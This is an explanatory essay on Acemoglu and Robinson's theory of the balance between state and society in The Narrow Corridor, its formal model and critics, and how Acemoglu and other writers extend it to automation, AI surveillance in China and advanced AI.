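# The Narrow Corridor and Daron Acemoglu's views on AI and power

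## The balance between state and society: the theory of 2017 to 2019

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and the University of Chicago political scientist James A. Robinson try to explain why some societies have political liberty when most, for most of history, have not. They argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to control that state, and that it fails when either becomes much stronger than the other. Acemoglu has since extended this concern about unchecked power to technology companies and artificial intelligence.

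Acemoglu and Robinson take their idea of liberty from John Locke. People have liberty when they can make choices about their own lives without asking permission or facing violence or intimidation. A state can take that away, and so can armed groups or kin where no state exists to stop them. Syrians faced both threats. In 2011 the Assad regime tortured children for writing an anti-government slogan on a wall. The state then collapsed across much of the country, groups such as Islamic State moved in, and the war killed as many as 500,000 people.

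Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that dividing power at the top works on its own, and they illustrate the problem with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. The people of Uruk beg the gods for relief from their tyrannical king, and the god Anu has a double, Enkidu, created to balance him. The two fight, then become friends and join forces. Constitutional checks can fail in the same way unless people outside the elite are organised enough to enforce them. On their account, British women won the vote because the suffragettes mobilised, broke the law and went to prison for it.

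### The four Leviathans

"Leviathan" is Thomas Hobbes's name for a state powerful enough to end the war of all against all. Acemoglu and Robinson keep the word and classify states by how powerful each is relative to its society.

An Absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order, or no state at all. Acemoglu and Robinson's usual example is the Tiv of Nigeria. In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, slides for a 2018 talk at the World Bank, they quote the anthropologist Paul Bohannan on how the Tiv used witchcraft accusations to bring down men who had gathered too much power. They attribute this to fear of a slippery slope, in which allowing a little hierarchy could end with one group dominating the rest.

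Life without a state also has a drawback, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the cage of norms. Where the state is weak, custom keeps the peace, but it does so by restricting what people may do. Caste in India is an example of a cage that persisted after a state arrived. Robinson told Nick Spencer, in an interview for *Prospect*, that India had assemblies as far back as the time of the Buddha and in that respect looked more like western Europe than like China. He thinks caste is why India did not follow the European path.

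A Despotic Leviathan is a state that dominates its society. The standard example is China, where Shang Yang, a political theorist of the fourth century BC, taught that "when the people are weak, the state is strong" and helped the rulers of Qin act on this idea. Such states can grow rich for a while, but their despotism becomes entrenched. Acemoglu said in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* that hopes of a smooth Chinese transition to democracy were misplaced after 2,500 years of despotism.

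A Paper Leviathan has a constitution and the other formal institutions of government but little ability to enforce its decisions. One of the book's examples is Colombia, where a road stayed unbuilt for a century. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this kind of weakness suits an elite that fears a mobilised public.

A Shackled Leviathan is a capable state that society keeps in check, and Acemoglu and Robinson think liberty lasts only under this kind of state. England became one slowly. In December 1596, some inhabitants of Swallowfield, a village in Wiltshire, wrote a constitution that provided for monthly meetings, a rule against interrupting and a paper book to record what they did. None of them had enough income to be among the 11 villagers on the 1594 tax return. Yet people of this middling sort ran the local state as jurors, constables and overseers of the poor, so the English state relied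 partly on the people it governed for its reach.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a more capable state gives people a reason to organise on a larger scale, and that an organised public demands more from the state and watches it more closely. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice runs as hard as she can and stays where she is. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who found that British protest mostly concerned local people and issues before the middle of the eighteenth century, and that mass politics had become national by 1833 as the state expanded.

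### The diagram

The book's central diagram plots the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical one. China is high on the left, and the Tiv are low on the right. The corridor runs between them, from the bottom left towards the top right, with Britain and the United States inside it. Paper Leviathans share the lower part of the diagram with the stateless societies, but they have the legal forms of a state.

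Acemoglu and Robinson describe a corridor rather than a door because entering it only begins a process. Elites have to get used to limits on their power, different groups in society have to learn to work together, and a country can fall out at any point. The corridor is narrow near the origin, where state and society are both weak, and widens further up. An early tax office or protest movement is hard to build and easy to crush. Once a country has working courts, a civil service and lasting associations, they are easier to expand, and the country can stay in the corridor even when one side gains a lead that would earlier have pushed it out. Other conditions also affect the corridor's width, including coerced labour, the kind of goods a country specialises in under globalisation and the international human rights movement.

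### The formal model

Acemoglu and Robinson circulated the mathematics before the book, in the 2017 paper *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*. The *American Political Science Review* published a revised version, *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, online in 2022 and in print in 2023.

The model has two players, each treated as a single decision-maker: the elite, which controls the state, and society, meaning everyone else. The elite holds a stock of state capacity, *s*, and society holds a stock of capacity to organise, *x*, both between 0 and 1. At every moment, each side decides how much to invest in its stock, while a fixed amount, δ, of that stock wears away.

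The two then compete for the country's whole income, and the winner takes it. The elite wins if *s* is at least as large as *x* plus a random shock, which represents the unpredictable part of the conflict. Most of what follows depends on the assumption that small shocks are more likely than large ones. A little extra capacity often decides the outcome when the sides are level, but it is worth almost nothing to either side when one is far ahead, because only a very large shock could then change the result. Acemoglu and Robinson write this marginal value as *h*(*x* − *s*), which peaks when the gap between *x* and *s* is zero.

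Investment gets more expensive the more a side does at once. A side whose stock has fallen below a threshold, γ, also pays a surcharge that grows with the shortfall. Each side invests up to the point where the marginal cost, *c*′, equals the marginal value, which gives the rule for society:

change in *x* = max{ (*c*′)⁻¹( *h*(*x* − *s*) − max{γ − *x*, 0} ), 0 } − δ

The rule for the elite is the same with *x* and *s* swapped.

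Numbers from the paper's simulation illustrate this. An investment of *i* costs 3.25*i*², so the marginal cost is 6.5*i*. The threshold is 0.35 and wear is 0.1. The marginal value *h* falls along a cosine curve from 1 at a gap of zero to 0 at a gap of one. The income at stake is set to 1 here, as in the paper's main theorem. (The simulation itself uses 0.6, at which even equally strong sides would invest only 0.092, less than wear, and weaken.) With both sides at 0.5, the marginal value is 1 and each invests 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154. That exceeds wear, so both grow. With one side at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, the marginal value drops to 0.095. The weaker side faces a surcharge of 0.25, which is more than the benefit, so it invests nothing.

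| Weaker side, stronger side | Marginal value of capacity | Weaker side invests | Stronger side invests | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.154 | 0.154 | both grow |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.905 | 0.139 | 0.139 | both grow |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.101 | weaker slips, stronger barely grows |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.015 | both shrink |

The bottom row is odd because the dominant side also nearly stops investing, since it has nobody left to beat. If the state dominates, society's capacity falls to zero and the state's own capacity falls from 0.9 to about 0.40, where investment just offsets depreciation. When the two sides are evenly matched, each one's capacity rises to 1. Economists call this pattern, which also appears in patent races and other contests, the discouragement effect.

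Three outcomes are therefore stable. In the first, both capacities reach their maximum, which the paper calls an inclusive state and the book calls a Shackled Leviathan. In the second, society's capacity ends at zero under a despotic state of middling capacity. In the third, the state's capacity ends at zero and society dominates. Which outcome a country reaches depends on where it starts. With the same numbers, the corridor also widens as capacities grow. A side with a capacity of 0.1 keeps growing only if its rival is less than about 0.2 ahead, while a side at 0.35 or above can keep growing even if its rival is 0.4 ahead.

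The players in this model care only about the present contest. When Acemoglu and Robinson let them look ahead, all three outcomes remain possible only if the players are impatient enough. Sufficiently patient players reach the inclusive outcome from any starting point. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption of impatience on the ground that ruling families die out or lose their states in war, which is plausible for early modern princes. Still, this means that despotism in the model results from short horizons as much as from a bad starting point.

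### Three small countries and a war

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the outcomes with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro, which they regard as fairly similar around 1600 except in the strength of their states. Swiss cantons had assemblies and sworn alliances, and fought local lords and the Habsburgs for two centuries while building common institutions. In Prussia, Frederick William, the Great Elector, won the right to collect taxes himself in 1653, used the money to build a bureaucracy and an army, and then broke the representative Estates. Montenegro's clans defeated every attempt at central government. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, they revolted, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860.

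War led the Swiss to unite and pushed Prussia into despotism, but in Montenegro its pressure was too weak to create a state. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a shock's effect depends on the existing balance between state and society. They use the same reasoning to explain why Poland entered the corridor after the Soviet collapse while Russia and Tajikistan stayed out. Later writers have added advanced AI to the shocks that could push a country out of the corridor.

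The claim that shackled states end up stronger than despotic ones rests on weaker evidence. Prussian taxes came to about 5% of national income in 1860, and Acemoglu and Robinson estimated the Swiss figure at about 10%. But the Swiss records they found cover only the central government, whose taxes came to 1.8%. They had no figures from the period for the cantons, which collected most of the taxes, so they based their estimate on the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018.

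The starting positions are a bigger worry. The authors say it is plausible that Prussia began in or near the inclusive region, but nobody measured it. Claudia Williamson Kramer, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, objects that it never makes clear what pulls a society one way or the other. Anyone who infers the starting point from the ending can fit the theory to any history. The paper does make predictions that could prove false. For instance, if two countries have equally strong societies and face the same shock in favour of the state, the one with the stronger state should be more likely to turn despotic. Testing this requires measuring the strength of both state and society.

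### Measuring the two axes with language models

Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to produce such numbers. He had four language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, work through the histories of twelve countries in ten-year periods. For each period, the model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened state and society, then scored the strength of each from 0 to 10 against a fixed rubric. It could see its own earlier scores when doing so. The exercise cost about $15.

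The models placed most countries where the book does. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout, China left it after 1949 as the state came to dominate society, and Chile left with the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. The exception was Zambia, which Songhori had classed as a Paper Leviathan but the models placed inside the corridor because of its peaceful transfers of power since 1991.

He then compared the scores of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with those of V-Dem, a large academic project that pools expert ratings of political systems. He used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two series follow the same rank order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For the power of society, the correlation was 0.89 in China and 0.87 in France, but −0.10 in the United States. The American figure means little because V-Dem rates civil society there as high throughout the period, with almost no change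 for the model's scores to match.

Two long series that both drift upwards will correlate anyway, so a stricter test is whether they change in the same periods. On this test, the agreement for society was weaker but mostly positive, with correlations of 0.66 in China and 0.40 in France. For the state, it mostly disappeared. Eight of the twelve countries fell between −0.33 and 0.24, and the highest figure, Somalia's 0.79, rests on six data points. This is partly because Songhori used V-Dem's rating of a state's authority over its territory, which puts even 1880s Iran near the top and so misses the later growth of bureaucracies and tax systems.

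Even the good correlations are weak evidence that the scores are accurate. V-Dem's ratings are almost certainly in the models' training data, so, as Songhori acknowledges, a model may be recalling the answer instead of working it out from the history. The same problem applies to the book. Songhori's scoring prompt names *The Narrow Corridor*, and his printed example, on Britain from 1829 to 1838, includes model output noting that Acemoglu and Robinson use this era as a case of movement within the corridor. If a model's training data included the book's verdict on a country, its score is not an independent test of that verdict. Agreement among the four models is also weak evidence, because they were trained on overlapping text. That agreement was only moderate, at just under 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want 0.8. The scores are an inexpensive first draft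 for historians to correct.

### Is "society" too vague?

Pierre Lemieux, an economist who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, finds its idea of society unclear. He argues that a modern population shares few preferences, and that most of what governments do in society's name helps some people at the expense of others. Revana Sharfuddin also writes, in Catalyst's *Book Review*, that the authors do not sufficiently define "society".

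In their slides, Acemoglu and Robinson define society as everyone outside the elite. Its power consists of norms against hierarchy and mobilisation from below, preferably in lasting institutions. Their formal paper adds a more exact criterion, the ability to solve collective action problems. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work, they explain that this requires ways for people to monitor one another, punish cheats and settle disputes.

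The complaint still holds in one respect, which is that the theory treats society as a single actor. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, a mostly admiring review, points out that factions can fight each other for control of the state without the state getting any stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson describe such conflicts in Weimar Germany and in Allende's Chile, but their diagram cannot represent them. A country in which two well-organised halves of the population each try to use the state against the other would score high on the power of society and could still be close to losing its liberty. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, also recommends examining the conflicts within both state and society.

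### Can the shackles hold on a growing state?

The classical liberals' other objection is more fundamental. Lemieux asks where the growth would stop if state and society must both keep growing to stay in the corridor. Taken to its limit, the race would give the state total power over society and society total power to resist it, which is absurd. Sharfuddin adds that politicians will get ahead of citizens in this race, because politicians make their living from politics and citizens have other things to do.

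Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind Friedrich Hayek's older version of this fear. The Beveridge Report of 1942 set out the plan for Britain's welfare state, and Hayek worried that such new institutions would gradually destroy the spirit of liberty even in a country with a strong tradition of it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a growing state can leave the corridor. They want society's power to grow along with the state's, and they reject keeping the state small because new problems will keep creating demand for state action.

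Acemoglu and Robinson use Sweden as evidence that a state can take on far more without turning despotic. During the Depression the Social Democrats built a coalition of workers and farmers, which parts of business later joined, and the state expanded with their support. They think the design of the policies helped. Universal benefits gave most people a stake in the arrangement, and trade unions had a formal role in monitoring it. Sweden also redistributed income partly by shaping wages directly. The standard advice in economics is to use taxes and transfers instead, but wage-setting needs less administration, and a smaller administration is easier to monitor. Lemieux is unconvinced, and points to the eight to ten years people wait for a rent-controlled flat in Stockholm. That is a fair criticism of Swedish housing policy, but it hardly shows that society has lost control of the state.

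The formal model deals with part of the absurdity. At the top corner, neither side has total power over the other. Each wins the contest half the time, but the state has become better able to tax and administer, and society better able to organise. The race also ends there, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson cap both capacities at 1. Because that cap is an assumption, it doesn't answer Lemieux's question about where to stop.

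Sharfuddin's point about busy citizens is harder to answer. The theorem assumes that a society as strong as the state finds it worthwhile to keep investing, and without that assumption the inclusive outcome disappears. The model also treats society as a single player, which receives the whole prize when it wins. A real citizen who spends her evenings at meetings gives up her own time for a tiny share of the benefit. Sweden's unions were one solution, because they watched the state for members who had no time to do it themselves. The model assumes such organisations exist, and the critics doubt whether a society can keep building them as fast as the state grows.

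## Who chooses the direction of technology: Power and Progress and the Nobel lecture, 2021 to 2025

*The Narrow Corridor* is mostly about rulers and the people they rule. Two years after it came out, Acemoglu applied the same worry about unchecked power to the companies and governments that decide what AI is for. In his essay *Harms of AI* (2021), he warned that firms with huge stores of data could weaken competition and invade privacy, that employers could automate too much work and hold down wages, and that AI could degrade the political discussion democracy depends on. He admitted there was no conclusive evidence yet that these harms were large or imminent, but he wanted to act before they became hard to reverse. He attributed the harm to the use of AI to strengthen corporations and governments against workers and citizens, not to the technology itself.

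Acemoglu had been less cautious in the *Washington Post* in July 2021, two months before the essay appeared. In *The AI we should fear is already here* (2021), he argued that AI was already displacing workers, helping China keep Uyghurs under surveillance and warping public debate on social media. He concluded that readers should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and attend to these harms.

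Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. He mainly objected that harm from AI now is no reason to expect safety later. He compared this reasoning to saying that because climate change worsens hurricanes today, we can forget about famine in 2100. Alexander also checked the evidence on jobs. The study Acemoglu cited, which he had co-written, found that workplaces exposed to AI cut hiring for non-AI positions, but it found no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

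Alexander is right about the logic. The article's only remark that bears on superintelligence is that the AI of the time did nothing close to true reasoning, which at most makes the danger distant. Acemoglu has since dropped even that premise. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that you would need your head in the sand to think AI is still a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together without understanding them, and he praised its work on mathematical proofs. The article could perhaps be defended if fear of superintelligence distracts people from acting on surveillance and wages. But Acemoglu gave no evidence that it does, and Alexander could point to the Asilomar conference, where researchers worried about present harms and those worried about future ones had agreed on shared goals.

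Another of Alexander's challenges is weaker. Acemoglu had called for oversight of AI by society and government, and Alexander asked how that would help against Chinese surveillance, which is already government oversight. *The Narrow Corridor* has an answer, which is that Chinese society has no means of watching the state that watches it. The book doesn't explain how anyone could create those means in China now.

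### When productivity gains reach workers

Acemoglu turned these complaints into a general theory with Simon Johnson, also an economist at MIT. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) attack an idea they call the productivity bandwagon, which holds that new machines make companies more productive, so the companies expand and hire more people. Their competitors do the same, and wages rise. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* calls it "painfully obvious" that none of this is automatic. Yet many simple economic models produce the bandwagon, because in them a worker's average output and the value of hiring one more worker rise together.

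In a Democracy Paradox podcast interview, *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity*, Acemoglu used an old joke to explain why high output per worker need not lead to more hiring or higher pay. The factory of the future employs a man and a dog. The man is there to feed the dog, and the dog is there to stop the man touching the machines. If the factory makes a million gadgets, output per worker is a million. But a second man would add nothing, and the factory would lose nothing by dismissing the first. Marginal productivity, the extra output from one more worker, is what gives an employer a reason to hire and to pay more, and in this factory it is about zero.

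For wages to rise, then, some new technology has to let people do useful things they could not do before. Testifying to a US Senate committee, Acemoglu (2023) gave the example of AI tools that make recommendations based on similar past cases. By contrast, what he and Johnson call so-so automation, such as a self-checkout kiosk or a poor customer-service bot, replaces a worker but saves the company little, so there is hardly any gain to spread through the rest of the economy.

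Workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains. If a few employers dominate a labour market and unions are weak, a company can keep the gains from higher productivity without raising pay. Prosperity therefore spreads only when both conditions are met.

### How a few people set the direction

Acemoglu and Johnson think that what a technology does to workers depends largely on choices, most of them made by a small group. In a modern democracy, this group persuades investors, researchers and politicians to act on its vision of progress, and rarely relies on force. Acemoglu traces one such vision to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose idea of machine intelligence encourages engineers to measure machines by how well they imitate people. He would prefer engineers to aim for usefulness, which a machine such as a calculator can have without being intelligent.

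Some evidence suggests that ideas of this kind affect pay. Acemoglu, with Alex He and Daniel le Maire, found that chief executives who had absorbed the doctrine of shareholder value, often at business school, paid lower wages. This is stronger evidence about how managers share out revenue than about whether their beliefs also change which machines engineers build.

Businesses often argue that competition forces them to automate. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that firms in countries with stronger labour institutions have made different choices and still compete internationally. This is a fair reply to the claim that firms have no choice, but it cannot show how much choice they have, because these countries also differ in their training systems, their industries and the age of their workers.

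If persuasion gives a few people this much influence, a better argument from outside may not change their minds. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore emphasize countervailing power, the ability of unions, voters and civic groups to resist those in charge. It has the same role as the power of society in *The Narrow Corridor*, except that it now opposes companies as well as the state.

*Power and Progress* takes Britain as its main historical case. From the middle of the eighteenth century, steam power, spinning machines and factories greatly increased output, but most people's real incomes rose little, and they worked longer hours with less control over their day. Many of the new entrepreneurs came from the middling sort, the same broad class that had helped to run Elizabethan villages. Their rise widened opportunity, but it did not give factory owners and workers the same interests. When the Luddites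 attacked textile machinery, the government crushed them, although some of them objected only to how employers were using the machines.

Workers' conditions improved during the nineteenth century. Railways created jobs for drivers, clerks and engineers, and workers gradually won the vote and legal protection for their unions. Acemoglu describes this as a long struggle to build new institutions and redirect technology. But the technology and the institutions changed over the same decades, which makes their effects hard to separate. On most estimates real wages were already rising by the 1850s, before Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 and unions a secure legal status in 1871. Countervailing power may have done more to sustain the gains than to start them.

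### Surveillance in China and social media

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the Chinese government has turned AI towards monitoring and censoring its citizens. They also criticise the business model of social media firms. These firms sell targeted advertising, so they earn more when people stay online, and outrage keeps people online. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Acemoglu also objected that a few engineers at an AI company decide what a chatbot may say. Democracies usually settle such limits in public, as Germany did when it banned Nazi propaganda.

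Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether AI surveillance in China works and whether it also helps the firms that supply it. They collected data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news from 2014 to 2020, and on almost 3 million government procurement contracts. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between police or other security agencies and firms that make facial-recognition AI.

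Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Because something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test using only the unrest that could be predicted from local weather. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

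It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at weather that tends to bring people on to the streets, and found that its effect was about a quarter smaller where police already had one standard deviation more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that technically advanced local governments happen to have calmer populations.

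This is decent but inconclusive evidence. People could control the amount of police AI, though not the weather. In two of the four versions of the test, the result just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors news, but Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for protests and for less sensitive events, which makes censorship a less likely explanation.

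The suppliers gained too. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although the researchers found only 176 export deals.

Acemoglu and Robinson argued that despotic states stifle the experimentation that innovation needs. Facial recognition in China looks like an exception, because there the state funds innovation in order to control people. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. But in their data, protest made the state more capable without giving society anything in return, which is only half of the Red Queen effect.

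### The remedies, and Gans's objection

Acemoglu and Johnson would stop large technology companies from taking people's data freely, and would let people bargain over it through data unions. They would tax digital advertising, consider breaking up the largest firms and give workers more say in how employers use technology. They also want governments to subsidise technology that helps workers, and to stop rewarding automation by taxing labour more heavily than capital. Acemoglu called the remedies "our weakest point". He thinks Europe's data protection law had the right aim but may have made matters worse, because companies found ways round it. He also admits that officials will often struggle to identify which technologies help workers.

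Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, admires the book's account of power but thinks it is wrong about AI. His *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* (2023) disputes two of the book's assumptions, one of which is that current AI brings only small gains in productivity. Gans cites increases of as much as 50% for programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. He also argues that companies have to reorganise so much to use AI that they will do so only when the gain is large.

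Acemoglu has been proved largely right about what AI can do, and this matters to his theory. In his 2021 article, he accepted that truly spectacular AI could create enough wealth to raise demand for labour elsewhere, but rejected that hope because the technology was not good enough. Better AI removes this reason, but it doesn't resolve the concern behind the joke about the man and the dog, because even a brilliant machine can leave a worker with nothing to add. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) predicted that AI would raise inequality less than earlier automation had, but would widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

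Gans also disputes the assumption that employers take a short-term view and throw away workers' hard-won knowledge. He cites an example from the book itself: demand for radiologists rose even though AI experts had said it was time to stop training them. Acemoglu's remarks about Tesla also support Gans's argument. Elon Musk automated too much, could not produce the cars he had promised and admitted the mistake. Firms do suffer in the market for some bad automation, but radiologists are highly trained specialists whom hospitals cannot easily replace. Customer-service staff are in a weaker position, and Gans himself expects their numbers to fall fairly quickly.

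### What rich and poor can each obtain

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu combined his work on institutions and technology in a single diagram, with the well-being of the poor on the horizontal axis and that of the rich on the vertical. A curve, which he calls the utility-technology possibilities frontier, shows the best combinations a society can reach under its institutions and the technologies available to it. "Rich" and "poor" are loose labels, and the rich may be landowners, colonists, or the managers and owners of capital who gain from automation.

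A society can move along the frontier, so that one group gains and the other loses. Weaker unions would move it towards the rich. The frontier itself can also shift inwards, or outwards, which makes it possible for both groups to gain. In practice the two kinds of change often happen together, because the ways elites take income tend to damage the economy. For example, if they take a share of wages, people work less.

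Acemoglu works this out in a small model. In the version used for his diagrams, the cost of effort to a worker rises with the square of the effort, so the elite's income is highest when it takes half of all wages. Taking more leaves both groups worse off, because workers put in so much less effort. An elite with no checks on its power may still take more than half, since it cannot credibly promise to stop there.

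### When an elite blocks a useful technology

A technology that makes a country richer could also enrich its ruling elite. Acemoglu argues that the elite may still block it because change can cost them their power. In each period, the elite earns *A* if it adopts the technology and keeps power, *B* if it adopts and loses power, and *C* if it blocks the technology, where *A* > *C* > *B*. Adoption carries a one-time risk, *p*, of losing power in the next period, and whoever holds power after that keeps it for good. The discount factor, δ, is how much the elite values income one period from now relative to income today, so a patient elite has a δ close to 1.

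Blocking brings *C* for ever, which is worth *C*/(1 − δ). Adopting brings *A* now, followed by *A* for ever with probability 1 − *p* or *B* for ever with probability *p*. In total that is worth

*A* + δ[(1 − *p*)*A* + *pB*]/(1 − δ)

Multiply both totals by 1 − δ, and blocking is better when *C* is greater than *A* − δ*p*(*A* − *B*). The elite therefore blocks when

δ > (*A* − *C*) / (*p*(*A* − *B*))

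Suppose *A* = 12, *B* = 4 and *C* = 10. If the chance of losing power is 0.5, the threshold is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 8), or 0.5, and any elite more patient than that blocks the technology. If the chance is 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.83. If the chance is below 0.25, the threshold is above 1, which no discount factor can reach, so the elite never blocks the technology.

Acemoglu notes that an elite may also look for a compromise version of the new technology, which brings in less but carries less risk because it comes with more surveillance or repression. The last row of this table adds such a version, with invented numbers, for an elite with a discount factor of 0.9.

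| Elite's choice | Income per period while in power | Chance of losing power | Total value to the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 10 | none | 100 |
| Adopt, high risk | 12 | 0.5 | 84 |
| Adopt, low risk | 12 | 0.2 | 105.6 |
| Adopt a safer, less productive version | 11 | 0.1 | 103.7 |

An elite facing the high risk would rather block the technology than adopt it, but it would prefer the safer version to both options. This fits the Chinese purchases of facial recognition, because a government that fears its citizens has little reason to block AI if it can choose the kind that helps to control them.

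In the model behind *The Narrow Corridor*, sufficiently patient players always reach the inclusive outcome. In the lecture's model, patience instead makes rulers more conservative, because they give more weight to the power they might lose for good. The earlier model assumes that a side that loses today's contest can compete again tomorrow, while the lecture's model assumes it cannot. Neither model alone is therefore enough to conclude that far-sighted rulers are good or bad for liberty.

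The lecture's condition also leaves out the risk of blocking AI. A government that rejects AI while its rivals adopt it may become poorer or weaker than they are, and lose power as a result. Including this risk would make blocking less attractive.

### AI as a critical juncture

Acemoglu calls AI a possible critical juncture, a period of disruption in which small differences between institutions can have large and lasting effects. He starts from the rise in American inequality, in which firms gained bargaining power over workers and new technology then favoured firms further. He and the economist Pascual Restrepo estimate that the uneven effects of automation account for about 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980.

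From there, Acemoglu draws two paths for AI. If companies use it to make workers more productive, the frontier moves outwards and the gains are more equal. If they use it for excessive automation, giving machines work that people would do better, the frontier moves inwards and most workers lose badly. He thinks unequal power alone would usually only tilt the frontier towards the powerful. But an ideology can move it inwards, because people who believe in automation for its own sake will pursue it even where it wastes money.

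These curves illustrate an argument. Acemoglu did not estimate them from data, and they cannot be used to determine which path a country is on. The gloomier path also depends on what AI can do. He described it as most likely if companies replace people before the technology is ready, but as AI improves, there are fewer tasks that people still do better. Automation may then be efficient and still leave many workers with little bargaining power. In that case, who owns the machines would be a bigger problem than the waste Acemoglu warns about in the lecture.

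## Other writers apply the corridor to advanced AI, 2023 to 2025

Up to 2025, Acemoglu wrote about AI mainly in terms of jobs, inequality and the direction of technology. Other writers asked what more advanced AI would do to the corridor, and their conclusions are not his or Robinson's. The economist Samuel Hammond gave one answer in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay series.

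Hammond asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, or line their walls with lead, or let the state ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. Agreeing not to use them would fail, because each person gains by cheating. Hammond thinks AI is already close to giving people this kind of power. Software can work out where bodies are in a room from disturbances in a Wi-Fi signal, identify people by their walk, and recover what someone typed from the sound of the keys.

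A state with such tools could watch everyone, and Hammond expects a few dangerous people to give it a reason to do so. Nineteen hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in September 2001, and the airport searches and surveillance powers that followed remained after the fear had faded. If AI lets a lone extremist do serious harm anywhere, shops and parks may end up with airport-style security.

Private actors could also outgrow the state. In his second essay, Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and the telegraph let American politicians monitor distant officials between 1817 and 1905, and that the federal bureaucracy grew as a result. AI should make monitoring much easier still, but a liberal constitution limits what a government may do with it. The Fifth Amendment, which protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, would restrict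 how police used even a near-perfect lie detector. An employer could secretly film a worker's face to detect lies, and the law against compulsory lie-detector tests would be almost impossible to enforce. Companies also adopt AI faster than government agencies do. Hammond therefore expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society, and then to be tempted to clamp down.

### The printing press and the default path

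Hammond compares AI to the printing press, which was about two centuries old when the English Civil War began, though printed output was only then taking off. Parliament's control of the press all but collapsed in 1643, which helped religious radicals find like-minded readers and organise against the Church while Parliament was challenging the king. In the longer run, printing also helped build the modern state, with the impersonal legal institutions on which individual rights came to depend.

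The comparison makes it plausible that an information technology can destabilize a state before it strengthens one. But it is a poor guide to when upheaval would come, or how much of it AI would cause. Religion, trade and taxation also changed over those two centuries, and Hammond himself calls the causes of the war "complex and manifold".

His third essay describes what he calls techno-feudalism, the path he expects if government adapts slowly. He gives New York taxis as a small-scale example. He writes that their share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that power over the market passed from a public commission to the ride-sharing companies.

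He then extrapolates, in what he calls informed speculation. In the early 2030s tax revenue falls, as income moves from labour to capital and AI accountants make everyone's finances more complicated. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so disputes go to private arbitration. Later in the decade, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and facial recognition. By the 2040s many cities have become company towns, and only a few scattered small jurisdictions keep the United States from being a failed state. In one of them, engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence, and nobody has the authority to stop them.

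Hammond defends private rules partly because people can avoid or leave gated communities and companies that monitor their staff. But in the 2040s he imagines, few people without private security venture beyond city limits except to travel between secure zones. This weakens his defense, because people who cannot safely leave a company town are not much freer than the subjects of a small despot.

### AGI inside government

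Hammond returned to the subject in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). He and his co-authors consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think it could push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

One danger is a Despotic Leviathan, a state that uses AGI to watch and control its citizens. Even ordinary laws could become oppressive if the state enforced them perfectly. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do it at empty junctions and usually go unpunished.

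The other danger is an Absent Leviathan. If private groups adopt AGI faster than government does, they could hide their money behind complex financial structures, invent identities or coordinate insurgencies, and the state could lose the authority to govern them. Bullock and colleagues examine these dangers in official decisions, the structure of agencies and democratic feedback.

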